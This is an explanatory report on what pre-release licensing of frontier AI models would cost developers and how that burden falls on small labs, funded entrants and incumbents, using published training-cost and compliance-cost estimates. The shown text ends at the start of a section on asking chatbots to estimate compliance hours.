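# The cost of pre-release licensing for frontier AI models, and how it falls on small and new developers

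## What pre-release licensing would require of a developer

Under pre-release licensing, a developer may not release an AI model until a public authority, or a body it has authorised, approves the model. Governments already regulate new aircraft and medicines this way. The proposals for AI cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed design for such a regime, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements.

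Defenders of licensing say its cost to small and new developers is negligible next to the cost of training the model, while critics say it would shut newcomers out and leave the market to existing companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, has warned against letting corporations use safety worries to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. Salvador, who favours licensing, calls the burden on small and new firms a "shallow" challenge, because few small firms train at the scale that would need a licence and subsidies could help the new firms that do. But Salvador considers the general overhead of added time and money a "deep" challenge, because reducing it may weaken scrutiny.

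The same approval cost can be a small burden for one developer and a large one for another. If an approval cost $2 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 40 per cent to the cost of a $5 million one. The burden therefore depends largely on which developers the rule covers and how much they spend on training.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the largest models of 2024 took on the order of 10^25 of them. Lawmakers often use total FLOP as the threshold that decides which models a rule covers, because it tracks risk reasonably well and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model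 without paying to train it. Some developers keep the file private and sell access through a website or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the file for anyone to download. Licence conditions can bind a company that runs the model for its customers, but they are hard to enforce once thousands of people have copied the file.

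### A licence and its alternatives

Unlike the other instruments, a licensing requirement keeps a model unreleased if the authority does nothing. Registration only requires the developer to tell the authority that a model exists or is coming. A transparency rule requires the developer to publish a safety plan, and perhaps its test results, and to follow the plan. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the developer needs nobody's consent to release a model, and courts or regulators step in once something has gone wrong. In a voluntary review, the developer chooses to let government testers examine the model before release, and can release it whatever they find.

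Each of these costs the developer less than a licence, at least until an accident happens. Salvador argues that a licence is worth the extra cost because disclosure and registration are too weak for risks of this size, and liability has gaps. A claimant must usually prove negligence in a technology that its own makers understand poorly. A company cannot pay for a harm larger than its assets. And a firm that already follows the industry's standard precautions has little legal reason to invent better ones. Legal scholars disagree about how serious these gaps are; Gabriel Weil has argued for putting tort law at the centre of AI governance. Because small developers have fewer assets to cover harm, the case for checking an equally dangerous model before release is strongest for the companies least able to pay for the check.

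Real proposals don't fit neatly into these categories. Salvador argues that a regulator with the power to order recalls is in practice an approval regulator, because it controls release. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, would similarly let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill falls short of a licence because a model could still be released unless the Secretary acted. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, comes closer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require the National Security Agency to review a model before release. The developer would generally have to carry out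 the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence before a frontier model's release as of early December 2026. In the United States, a presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of frontier models and, as MeriTalk notes, expressly gave no authority for mandatory licensing. The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. Six companies signed a separate voluntary accord that month and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.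 Several states have passed binding laws on transparency and audits. In the European Union, the Commission gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which call for documentation and risk assessment but no approval before release. Some US proposals would go further. Senate negotiators have a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a federal charter that every AI company, including small ones, would need in order to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that under US administrative law an agency would need a new statute to impose licensing. Democrats take control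 of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law might contain, and President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

### The steps of an approval

No statute sets out what a developer would have to do, so the fullest account is Salvador's design. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft and gives the work to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The process would cover any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold no known model had reached when Salvador wrote. It has five phases, and the developer needs the agency's agreement to move from one to the next.

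In the planning phase, the developer discusses the design and timetable with the agency and reports how much computation it intends to use. If that amount is below the threshold, the process normally ends there. The agency may still include a smaller model in the licensing process if it has a new architecture or some other unusual feature. This matters to a small lab whose selling point is a cheaper way of training.

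Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. The application contains a full specification of the model, its training data and its intended release; a timetable with the exact computation; forecasts of the model's performance at checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training; the safety measures for the training run; and evidence of security at every site that will train or store the model. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the application. Errors in the forecasts can be expensive, because a developer that predicts too much capability pays for security its model does not need, and one that predicts too little risks a halt in mid-run. An established company can extrapolate from its earlier models, while a new one has less evidence on which to base its forecasts.

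While the model trains, the agency compares each checkpoint with the forecast and can demand tighter security or, in extreme cases, stop the run. During training, the agency and the developer also write the certification basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet. They then write a plan for testing whether it meets them.

After training, the developer tests the model with benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behaviour. The testers must look for the model's worst behaviour using whatever tools its future users will have. For an open-weight model, those tools include further training that removes the safeguards, so it is harder for the developer to show that the model is safe. If no single test can show that the model meets a requirement, the developer combines the evidence into a structured argument, often called a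 safety case. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and can add its own. If the model fails, the developer can either change it and rerun a large share of the tests or accept a narrower release.

If its application succeeds, a developer receives two documents, one setting the conditions for lawful release and the other listing its duties after release. These duties include re-evaluating the model as new techniques for getting more out of it appear, reporting harmful incidents, and undergoing inspections. The agency can fine the developer or withdraw the approval.

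| Step | What the developer must supply | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Application, capability forecasts, secure sites | Paperwork; security; waiting while staff and rented chips stand idle |
| During training | Checkpoint tests, a plan for the final tests | Evaluation; paperwork; waiting, if the agency stops the run |
| After training | Test results, safety case, access for the agency | Evaluation; paperwork; waiting for a decision |
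| Release | Limits on users and uses, monitoring | Access restriction, including the customers it turns away; security |
| After release | Repeat tests, incident reports, inspections | Evaluation; paperwork |

Only part of this is a compliance cost, meaning what a developer spends or loses solely because of a rule. Large developers already set aside time for red teaming before a release, so their compliance cost would come from the tests the agency requires beyond their own. For a lab that does little such testing, nearly all of the agency's testing would be an added cost.

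Salvador expects the overhead to shrink because the phases follow the order in which developers already work, test planning overlaps with training, and the agency can begin checking evidence before the last test is finished. This reduces the overhead of the later steps, but not of the authorisation before training, which has no equivalent in ordinary development. A company that has already hired its researchers and reserved its chips pays for every week the board takes to decide. A lighter regime could omit this step. Mark and Scher treat training, the release of weights and the opening of an API as separate gates, and Salvador accepts that an early regime might begin by requiring approval only before release.

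The cost of evaluations is harder to estimate. Salvador doesn't propose a list of requirements, remarking that a sufficient one would probably be longer than the whole document, and describes writing a reliable list as perhaps the most threatening challenge to the scheme. Because the tests are unspecified, any estimate has to draw on what developers pay for evaluations and audits today.

### Small labs, funded entrants and incumbents

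Small developers and new developers face different problems. A small lab has modest funds and trains capable models cheaply, often publishing the weights, and may have done so for years. A funded entrant is a new developer with large investment and little or no revenue. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached a valuation of $24 billion in May 2024, about a year after its founding. An incumbent has large revenue from models already on sale.

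For a small lab, the main problem is money. Much of the work above looks like a fixed cost, since a safety case is not much shorter for a cheaper model, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. A well-funded new developer can pay for the safety case but suffers more from delay, because it has no older product to sell while it waits, and from having no record with the regulator. In Salvador's design, the board decides how closely to supervise a project partly by the applicant's maturity and its experience of the process, so being new is itself a disadvantage. Salvador acknowledges that research on product approval points the same way: firms that apply often tend to get faster decisions and face a lighter burden of proof. Subsidies would help a small lab with its bills but would do much less for a new developer waiting for a decision.

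Whether a small lab needs a licence depends on how the threshold changes over time. Salvador cites a forecast by the security analyst Paul Scharre that the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost about $1 million by 2028. The cost falls because the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, these trends cut the cost by factors of 64 and 4, or 256 together, which takes $150 million to roughly $0.6 million, close to Scharre's figure. Only the second trend lowers the cost of reaching a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP, which would still be about $37 million in 2028.

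A regulator that keeps the licensing threshold fixed exempts most small labs, even though they may eventually be able to build models with dangerous capabilities. If it lowers the threshold to keep up with those capabilities, it covers labs whose entire training budget could be smaller than the cost of applying. Salvador suggests a tiered system, in which developers would only have to report smaller models and the full process would apply to the largest.

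## What it costs to train a frontier model

The percentage that licensing adds to the cost of a model depends on what that cost includes. Published figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they include different expenses.

Developers rarely publish their training costs, so outsiders have to estimate them. The most detailed attempt is *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing and money going into AI. They gathered the type and number of chips and the length of each run from developers' disclosures and press reports, looked up chip prices, and estimated the cost in several ways.

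### Three ways to count one run

A developer that buys its chips still owns them when training ends, though by then they are worth less. The amortised cost of a run is the value the chips lose while it lasts, plus the electricity. Cottier and colleagues start from the purchase price of each chip, including its share of the server and the network. They reduce that price if the chip is no longer new when training begins, then charge the run for the hours it uses:

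amortised hardware cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value as newer ones offer more computation per dollar.

Estimating the cost from cloud rental prices is simpler, because it only requires multiplying the chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly price. These estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think they overstate what frontier developers pay, since those developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. The rental estimates are more accurate for a small lab that rents at market prices.

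Buying a training cluster costs far more than using it for a final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised hardware and energy for the final run cost $40 million.

Suppose a developer trains for 100 days on 10,000 new chips, each costing $40,000 with its server and cabling (round numbers, for illustration). The chips cost $400 million to buy. The run uses up about $35 million of their value. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $48 million.

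An approval cost is money that the developer never gets back, so the fair comparison is with the hardware value used up in training or the rent paid for the hardware. The purchase price shows how much capital a newcomer needs before it can start. Mixing the two distorts the argument over licensing, because a $2 million approval would add 5 per cent to the $40 million cost of training GPT-4 but 0.25 per cent to the $800 million purchase price of its hardware.

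### How the 2024 forecast has fared

Cottier and colleagues applied the amortised method to 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. They found that the cost of the final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gave a factor of 2.5, which suggests that the trend is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. If the trend continued from GPT-4's $40 million, a final run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027.

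According to Fortune (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted in 2023 that models costing over $1 billion to train would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model was possible by 2025.

The trend of 2.4-times annual growth implies that a record training run would cost roughly $310 million in mid-2025 and $740 million in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train and used 246 million chip-hours. That is well above the trend, but it is about $2 per chip-hour, which looks like a rental price. If it is one, the equivalent amortised cost may be nearer $250 million, a little below the trend.

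Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to around $400 million, which is a little over half of what the trend implied for that date. One reason for the shortfall is that OpenAI broke its pattern of scaling up training computation about 100 times with each full generation of GPT. Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception and expects growth to return to trend.

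So the forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2027 looks slightly late. The chart includes only models for which Epoch has an estimate, so it would omit a billion-dollar run whose developer revealed nothing.

### From the final run to the development cost

Before the final run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates data, and trains models that it never releases. To include this work in their cost estimates, Cottier and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that each whole project used between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as its final run. They based staff costs on the people credited on each model, estimating how much of their time it took and what they earned, with a median of $330,000 a year including shares.

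*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a June 2024 summary by the same researchers, puts hardware at 47 to 67 per cent of the development cost, research staff at 29 to 49 per cent and energy at 2 to 6 per cent. A later version of the paper lowers the top of the hardware range to 64 per cent. Neither version includes the cost of buying training data or of the building that houses the cluster.

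They estimate that hardware for the whole GPT-4 project cost $90 million. If that was between 47 and 64 per cent of the total, GPT-4 cost roughly $140 million to $190 million to develop, about four times the cost of its final training run. Sam Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million, which Fortune reported, is consistent with this but too vague to confirm it.

Company accounts give a different view. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the computation behind each released model, assuming that chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and run well below their peak speed. They then divided that cost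 by the research computing bill:

- OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and final runs took 9.6 per cent of it.
- MiniMax spent $141 million over the year to September 2025, and final runs took 22.6 per cent, or about $32 million.
- Z.ai spent $216 million over the year to June 2025, and final runs took 12.3 per cent, or about $27 million.

The estimates are highly uncertain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to around 12 per cent. Z.ai's cost figure covers computing services it bought from others but not its own hardware.

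These companies spent between 4 and 10 times as much on research computing as on final training runs, well above the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a single project. Much of the difference probably arises because a company's annual spending also covers basic research and abandoned models, some of which will contribute only to later releases or to none. Annual spending therefore overstates the cost of any one model, but it is a good measure of what a company must spend to stay in the business. It may be the more useful number for a small lab facing a licensing requirement, because the lab would have to pay for approvals from the same annual budget.

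Incumbents' budgets have since grown far beyond these figures. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, which draws on leaked documents, reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, including staff. Anthropic, which filed to list its shares in October 2026, reported spending $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The company's own use of Claude isn't a development cost in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic does not publish a breakdown of the total.

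### Cheap models and what they leave out

The lowest widely cited figure is for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million. The cloud company Lambda suggested about the same figure in 2020 for training GPT-3, a much weaker model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as its example of a count that is too narrow. The model's training relied heavily on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. The $6 million did not include the cost of training the teacher, DeepSeek's own R1.

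Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything they spend on computing and data for a project, including teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues regard that as a loophole, because a company could stay under a legal cut-off based on cost or computation by moving work into categories that aren't counted. A developer that reports a very low training cost can also present any compliance cost as crushing, which gives it another reason to undercount.

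Under these principles, the cost of a distilled model depends on how the developer got the teacher model. A developer that trained the teacher itself counts the teacher's full training cost. One that paid to query another company's model counts what it paid, estimating if necessary. A teacher that the developer downloaded for free adds no cost, because anyone else could start from the same model. The principles include a suggested exception for models that the developer itself published within about the previous six months. Without it, a developer could release a half-finished model and then treat it as free.

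Casper and colleagues would exclude from development cost any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, so that a threshold does not discourage caution. This also suits a comparison with licensing, because the same safety tests would otherwise count toward both the development cost and the compliance cost. But their definition also excludes salaries, which Cottier and colleagues put at a third to a half of the total if staff shares are included, so figures from the two methods are not interchangeable.

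DeepSeek's $6 million figure covers only its final training run. If that run took the same share of research computing as the final runs at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total research computing budget would be about $27 million to $63 million, before salaries. This is an extrapolation from three other companies and could be well off. A $2 million approval would add a third to the cost of a $6 million run, but only 3 to 7 per cent to the larger budget.

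Cheap followers remain the hard case for licensing, because distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) makes a capable model cheaper to train but not to test. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer from the leaders could match them for a fraction of the cost. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Denain and Wu checked whether followers spend proportionately less on experiments. MiniMax appeared to and Z.ai did not, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

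### What new labs raise and spend

New developers with investor funding can spend much more. xAI put an estimated $490 million into Grok 4, which it released when it was about two years old. Anthropic, founded in 2021, spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion on computing and had revenue of $1.16 billion, with investors covering the gap.

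Investors have supplied much more since. OpenAI had raised $190 billion by June 2026, according to Mint's *Big Tech seeks to sell cheaper AI. Can India benefit?*, including $122 billion in a single round in March, according to Jacobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total at $141 billion. Anthropic held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. On those numbers, it had used only about $10 billion of outside money, on top of what it earned, to become one of the largest companies in the field.

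OpenAI and Anthropic are incumbents now, so their recent fundraising is a poor guide to what a lab founded this year could raise, but their history shows how much capital goes into computing infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of spending on computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing linked to it. Much of that lending came before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so lenders were relying on future sales. A rule that could hold back a product would directly affect that kind of lending.

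The high cost of training is the basis for the claim that licensing would add little to developers' costs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training will soon be beyond any start-up without a computing partnership with a very large technology company, and that compliance would be "a small fraction" of the cost of development. He doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. His account fits Anthropic, which has received about $18 billion from Amazon and $23 billion from Google. It fits DeepSeek-V3 much less well, and Belfield concedes that his scenarios would be less compelling if better algorithms made large training runs less necessary.

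The estimates below cover different costs, so dividing a training figure from one row by a development figure from another would be misleading. The company-wide figures cover a year, except Anthropic's, which covers six months.

| Level | Cost | What it covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, training | Under $6 million | DeepSeek-V3, without its teacher model | DeepSeek's figure (2024), cited by Casper and colleagues (2025) |
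| Low, development | $27–63 million | The same model, scaled up to include other research computing; no salaries | Extrapolated from Denain and Wu (2026) |
| Middle, training | $40 million | GPT-4, amortised hardware and energy | Cottier and colleagues (2024) |
| Middle, training | $27 million and $32 million | All final runs in a year at Z.ai and MiniMax | Calculated from Denain and Wu (2026) |
| Middle, development | $140–190 million | GPT-4, including experiments and staff | Calculated from Cottier and colleagues (2024) |
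| Middle, development | $141 million and $216 million | A year's research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai; no salaries | Denain and Wu (2026) |
| High, training | $490 million | Grok 4 | Epoch AI, for a 2025 model |
| High, development | $5 billion | OpenAI's research computing in 2024; no salaries | Denain and Wu (2026) |
| High, development | At least $5.93 billion | Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware (2026) |

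## Published estimates of compliance cost

Belfield expects compliance to take a "small fraction" of development cost but gives no figure. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, puts it at between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model. This is the closest published estimate of what the safety work required for a licence would cost. Other estimates cover narrower duties, such as reporting to the US government. None of these estimates covers a licence itself, including the wait for a decision.

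### The Future Society's calculation

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* came out in December 2023, while EU negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act. It covers Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft. Before putting a general-purpose model on the market, its developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test the model throughout its development, write technical documentation and run a quality management system (procedures for checking its own compliance). The article did not require any authority to approve the model. The Future Society chose this text because it was the strictest under negotiation, and so treated the result as an upper bound.

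It counted only the costs that it thought the article would add, in three parts. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they were:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five people work for three months. Three are operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found advertised for such a job at Anthropic.
- **External evaluation, €101,162.** Outside experts spend ten days on the model at $3,000 a day. A flat fee adds €30,000, and one and a half of the developer's own staff spend a month helping. That makes about €92,000, and a 10 per cent chance of failing and paying for a second evaluation brings it to €101,162.
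- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act put documentation for a high-risk AI system at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system at about €330,000.

The total is about €824,000, compared with an investment of €60.7 million. For larger models, The Future Society assumed that the internal evaluation would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in computation. It also assumed a higher chance of failing the first external evaluation, reaching 90 per cent at 10^26 FLOP, and that evaluators would need three months instead of one for a model of that size. It left the documentation cost unchanged.

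| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €508,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €161,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €457 million | €1,993 million |
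| Share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compliance cost rises by about 70 per cent while the investment grows 33-fold. Most of the compliance cost is therefore fixed, and it falls as a percentage of investment almost entirely because the investment grows.

### What the cost is a percentage of

The €60.7 million investment in a 10^24 model consists of €19.3 million for hardware and energy and €41.4 million for a year's labour. The Future Society derived the labour figure from OpenAI's 2022 staff costs of $89.3 million by assuming that half of the staff worked on GPT-4, and it used the same figure for every size of model. Two-thirds of the investment in the smallest model is therefore based on OpenAI's staff costs.

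If labour is excluded from the investment, compliance costs equal 4.3 per cent of it. That overstates the share, because every lab has staff costs. For a lab that spent €5 million on staff, the share would be about 3.4 per cent.

The hardware figure is the price of buying the chips. The Future Society justifies this by saying that capital is the bottleneck for frontier developers and that cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent to them. That was a fair description of the six private developers it counted with models above 10^24 FLOP: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. But The Future Society ignored the chips' remaining value after training, and a small lab may rent chips instead of buying them.

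The same €824,000 is about 16 per cent of a final training run of €5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported for V3. It is between 1.4 and 3.3 per cent of the wider research budget of $27 million to $63 million extrapolated for DeepSeek above.

For a model the size of GPT-4, it matters less whether the compliance cost is compared with the final training run or the wider development budget. The cost of €1.03 million is about 2.8 per cent of the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for the final run, and 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of the development cost calculated from their figures. On these assumptions, The Future Society's description of its result as "negligible" is reasonable for the developer of such a model, but it doesn't apply to a lab with a €5 million run.

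Compliance cost as a percentage of hardware cost will also tend to rise for a model of a given size. If the computation that a dollar buys has doubled every two years since the end of 2023, the hardware for a 10^24 model now costs about €7 million instead of €19 million. Evaluators' salaries have not fallen, so compliance would now cost about 12 per cent as much as the hardware.

### What the estimate leaves out

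The Future Society assumed that a five-person team would work for three months on top of the red-teaming that, it said, all the affected companies already did. A small lab may have no red team. If it had to employ the same five people for a year, its bill would come to €1.9 million, or 38 per cent of a €5 million run. But The Future Society used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times the European level. Halving them reduces the original bill to about €620,000, or 12 per cent of the same run.

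The Future Society's estimate omits three costs that a licence would bring. It includes no money for protecting the weights, although Article 28b called for an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and none for restricting who can use the model. It also omits the cost of delay, even though The Future Society expected nine out of ten models at 10^26 FLOP to fail their first external evaluation and all of them to pass the second. The estimate includes the developer's payment for the second evaluation, but not the cost of fixing the model or of the weeks in which it can't be sold. Under a licence, a failed evaluation would stop the release, and these two costs could easily be the largest.

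The smaller omissions are the duties the article imposed on data governance, logging energy use and summarising copyrighted training data. The Future Society argued that developers already did much of what the article required, or that some of it would save them money.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation, and it recommended them for models of 10^24 FLOP "with great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. A low percentage helped its case, but several of its choices, including the salaries and the second evaluation, raised the cost estimate. It also published enough of its working for others to redo the calculations. It described these as back-of-the-envelope, made before any technical standards existed for the article. The choices that favour its conclusion mostly concern the investment figure and which costs it counted.

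The negotiators did not adopt Article 28b. The final Act has two tiers, and only models that pose a "systemic risk" carry the heavier duties on safety and security, as the think tank interface explains. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The 10^24 model with the 1.34 per cent compliance cost would normally fall in the lighter tier, so the highest figure in the calculation is for a burden that EU law doesn't impose. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros, far below The Future Society's €234 million. The estimated €981,000 compliance cost would be 1 to 5 per cent of the cost of a training run between €20 million and €90 million.

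### The cost of documentation and reporting

Paperwork makes up 44 per cent of The Future Society's cost estimate for the smallest model, and nearly all of that is the quality management system. The Commission's figure of €330,000 for such a system was meant for makers of high-risk products that use AI, such as medical software. The Future Society applied it to general-purpose models, reasoning that they are more complicated but that Article 28b was less demanding, and that these differences roughly cancel out. A company would probably not need a new system for each model, so a developer that releases several could spread the cost across them, while a lab with one model could not.

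Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a consultancy's study of the Commission's method, gives the example of a smaller company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and about €3.4 million of spending on AI research and development. At €330,000, the system would use up almost a tenth of that research budget. Intellera also points out that the Commission calculated part of the total cost as a fixed proportion of the value of the whole AI market. That calculation can't show whether small companies pay proportionately more, because it assumes that the burden grows in line with the market.

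Reporting without a quality management system looks much cheaper. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they were training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions about security, ownership of the weights and red-teaming results. The Bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the Bureau had finalised the rule.

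The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to be covered, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. Each would spend 333 hours a year on reporting if there were 15, or 1,000 hours if there were five. The Bureau gave no cost in dollars, but at $56.40 an hour, the blended wage California's economists used for similar work, 333 hours would cost about $19,000.

Industry groups including the US Chamber of Commerce told the Bureau that its estimate of 5,000 hours for the whole industry was far too low. The highest published figure comes from Peko Wan, the head of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. At a consultant's rate of about $150 an hour, that would buy roughly 3,800 to 5,400 hours, about as many as the Bureau expected for the whole industry. Pundi X does not train frontier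 models, so Wan's figure is an outsider's guess. Even $815,500 is about half a per cent of the $150 million or more that a 10^26 FLOP model cost to train in 2024.

These figures suggest that reporting alone is cheap for any developer above that threshold, but they give little indication of what the rule would cost a small lab. The Bureau expected no small business to train at that scale, so it certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses and never estimated their costs. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objects to the threshold on other grounds, arguing that it could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects.

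The most detailed official estimates come from California, but they are for privacy rules, not AI licensing. The state's privacy agency proposed requiring businesses that handle personal data to carry out risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, and to let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year, including $207 million for the risk assessments and $835 million for the rules on automated decisions.

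The large totals come from modest costs multiplied by many businesses. California's privacy law covers 52,326 of them. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours, or $6,768 per business. For automated decisions, they assumed a software developer would work four to six hours a day for 60 days, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. They based those hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what experts had told them about the other parts. They also didn't know how many businesses the rules would reach, so they averaged the costs for a quarter, half and all of the businesses.

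The agency later narrowed the rules. According to the National Law Review (2025), the May 2025 draft dropped its regulation of AI and cut the projected first-year cost by $2.25 billion, or 64 per cent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the estimated ten-year cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. The cost of a future licence could likewise depend heavily on how its rules are drafted.

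The final figures also include a rare official comparison of small and typical businesses. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a small business would pay $6,058 to $38,225 at first and then $16,377 a year, while a typical business would pay $6,058 to $65,312 and then $20,431 a year. The small business's annual cost is about 80 per cent of the typical one's, as one would expect if the cost is largely fixed. These figures are forecasts, however, and none of the duties involves testing a frontier model.

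Business critics think even the original California estimate was too low. In comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce, CMC (2024) objected that it counted only wages and payments to contractors, and left out the effects of customers or businesses changing their behaviour because of the rules. The Future Society's calculation also leaves out these effects. For a licence, they would include customers going elsewhere while a model waits for approval.

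### Asking language models for the cost

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses chatbots to estimate compliance time. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at a company covered by the rules and estimate how many hours the work would take in the first year and in later years.

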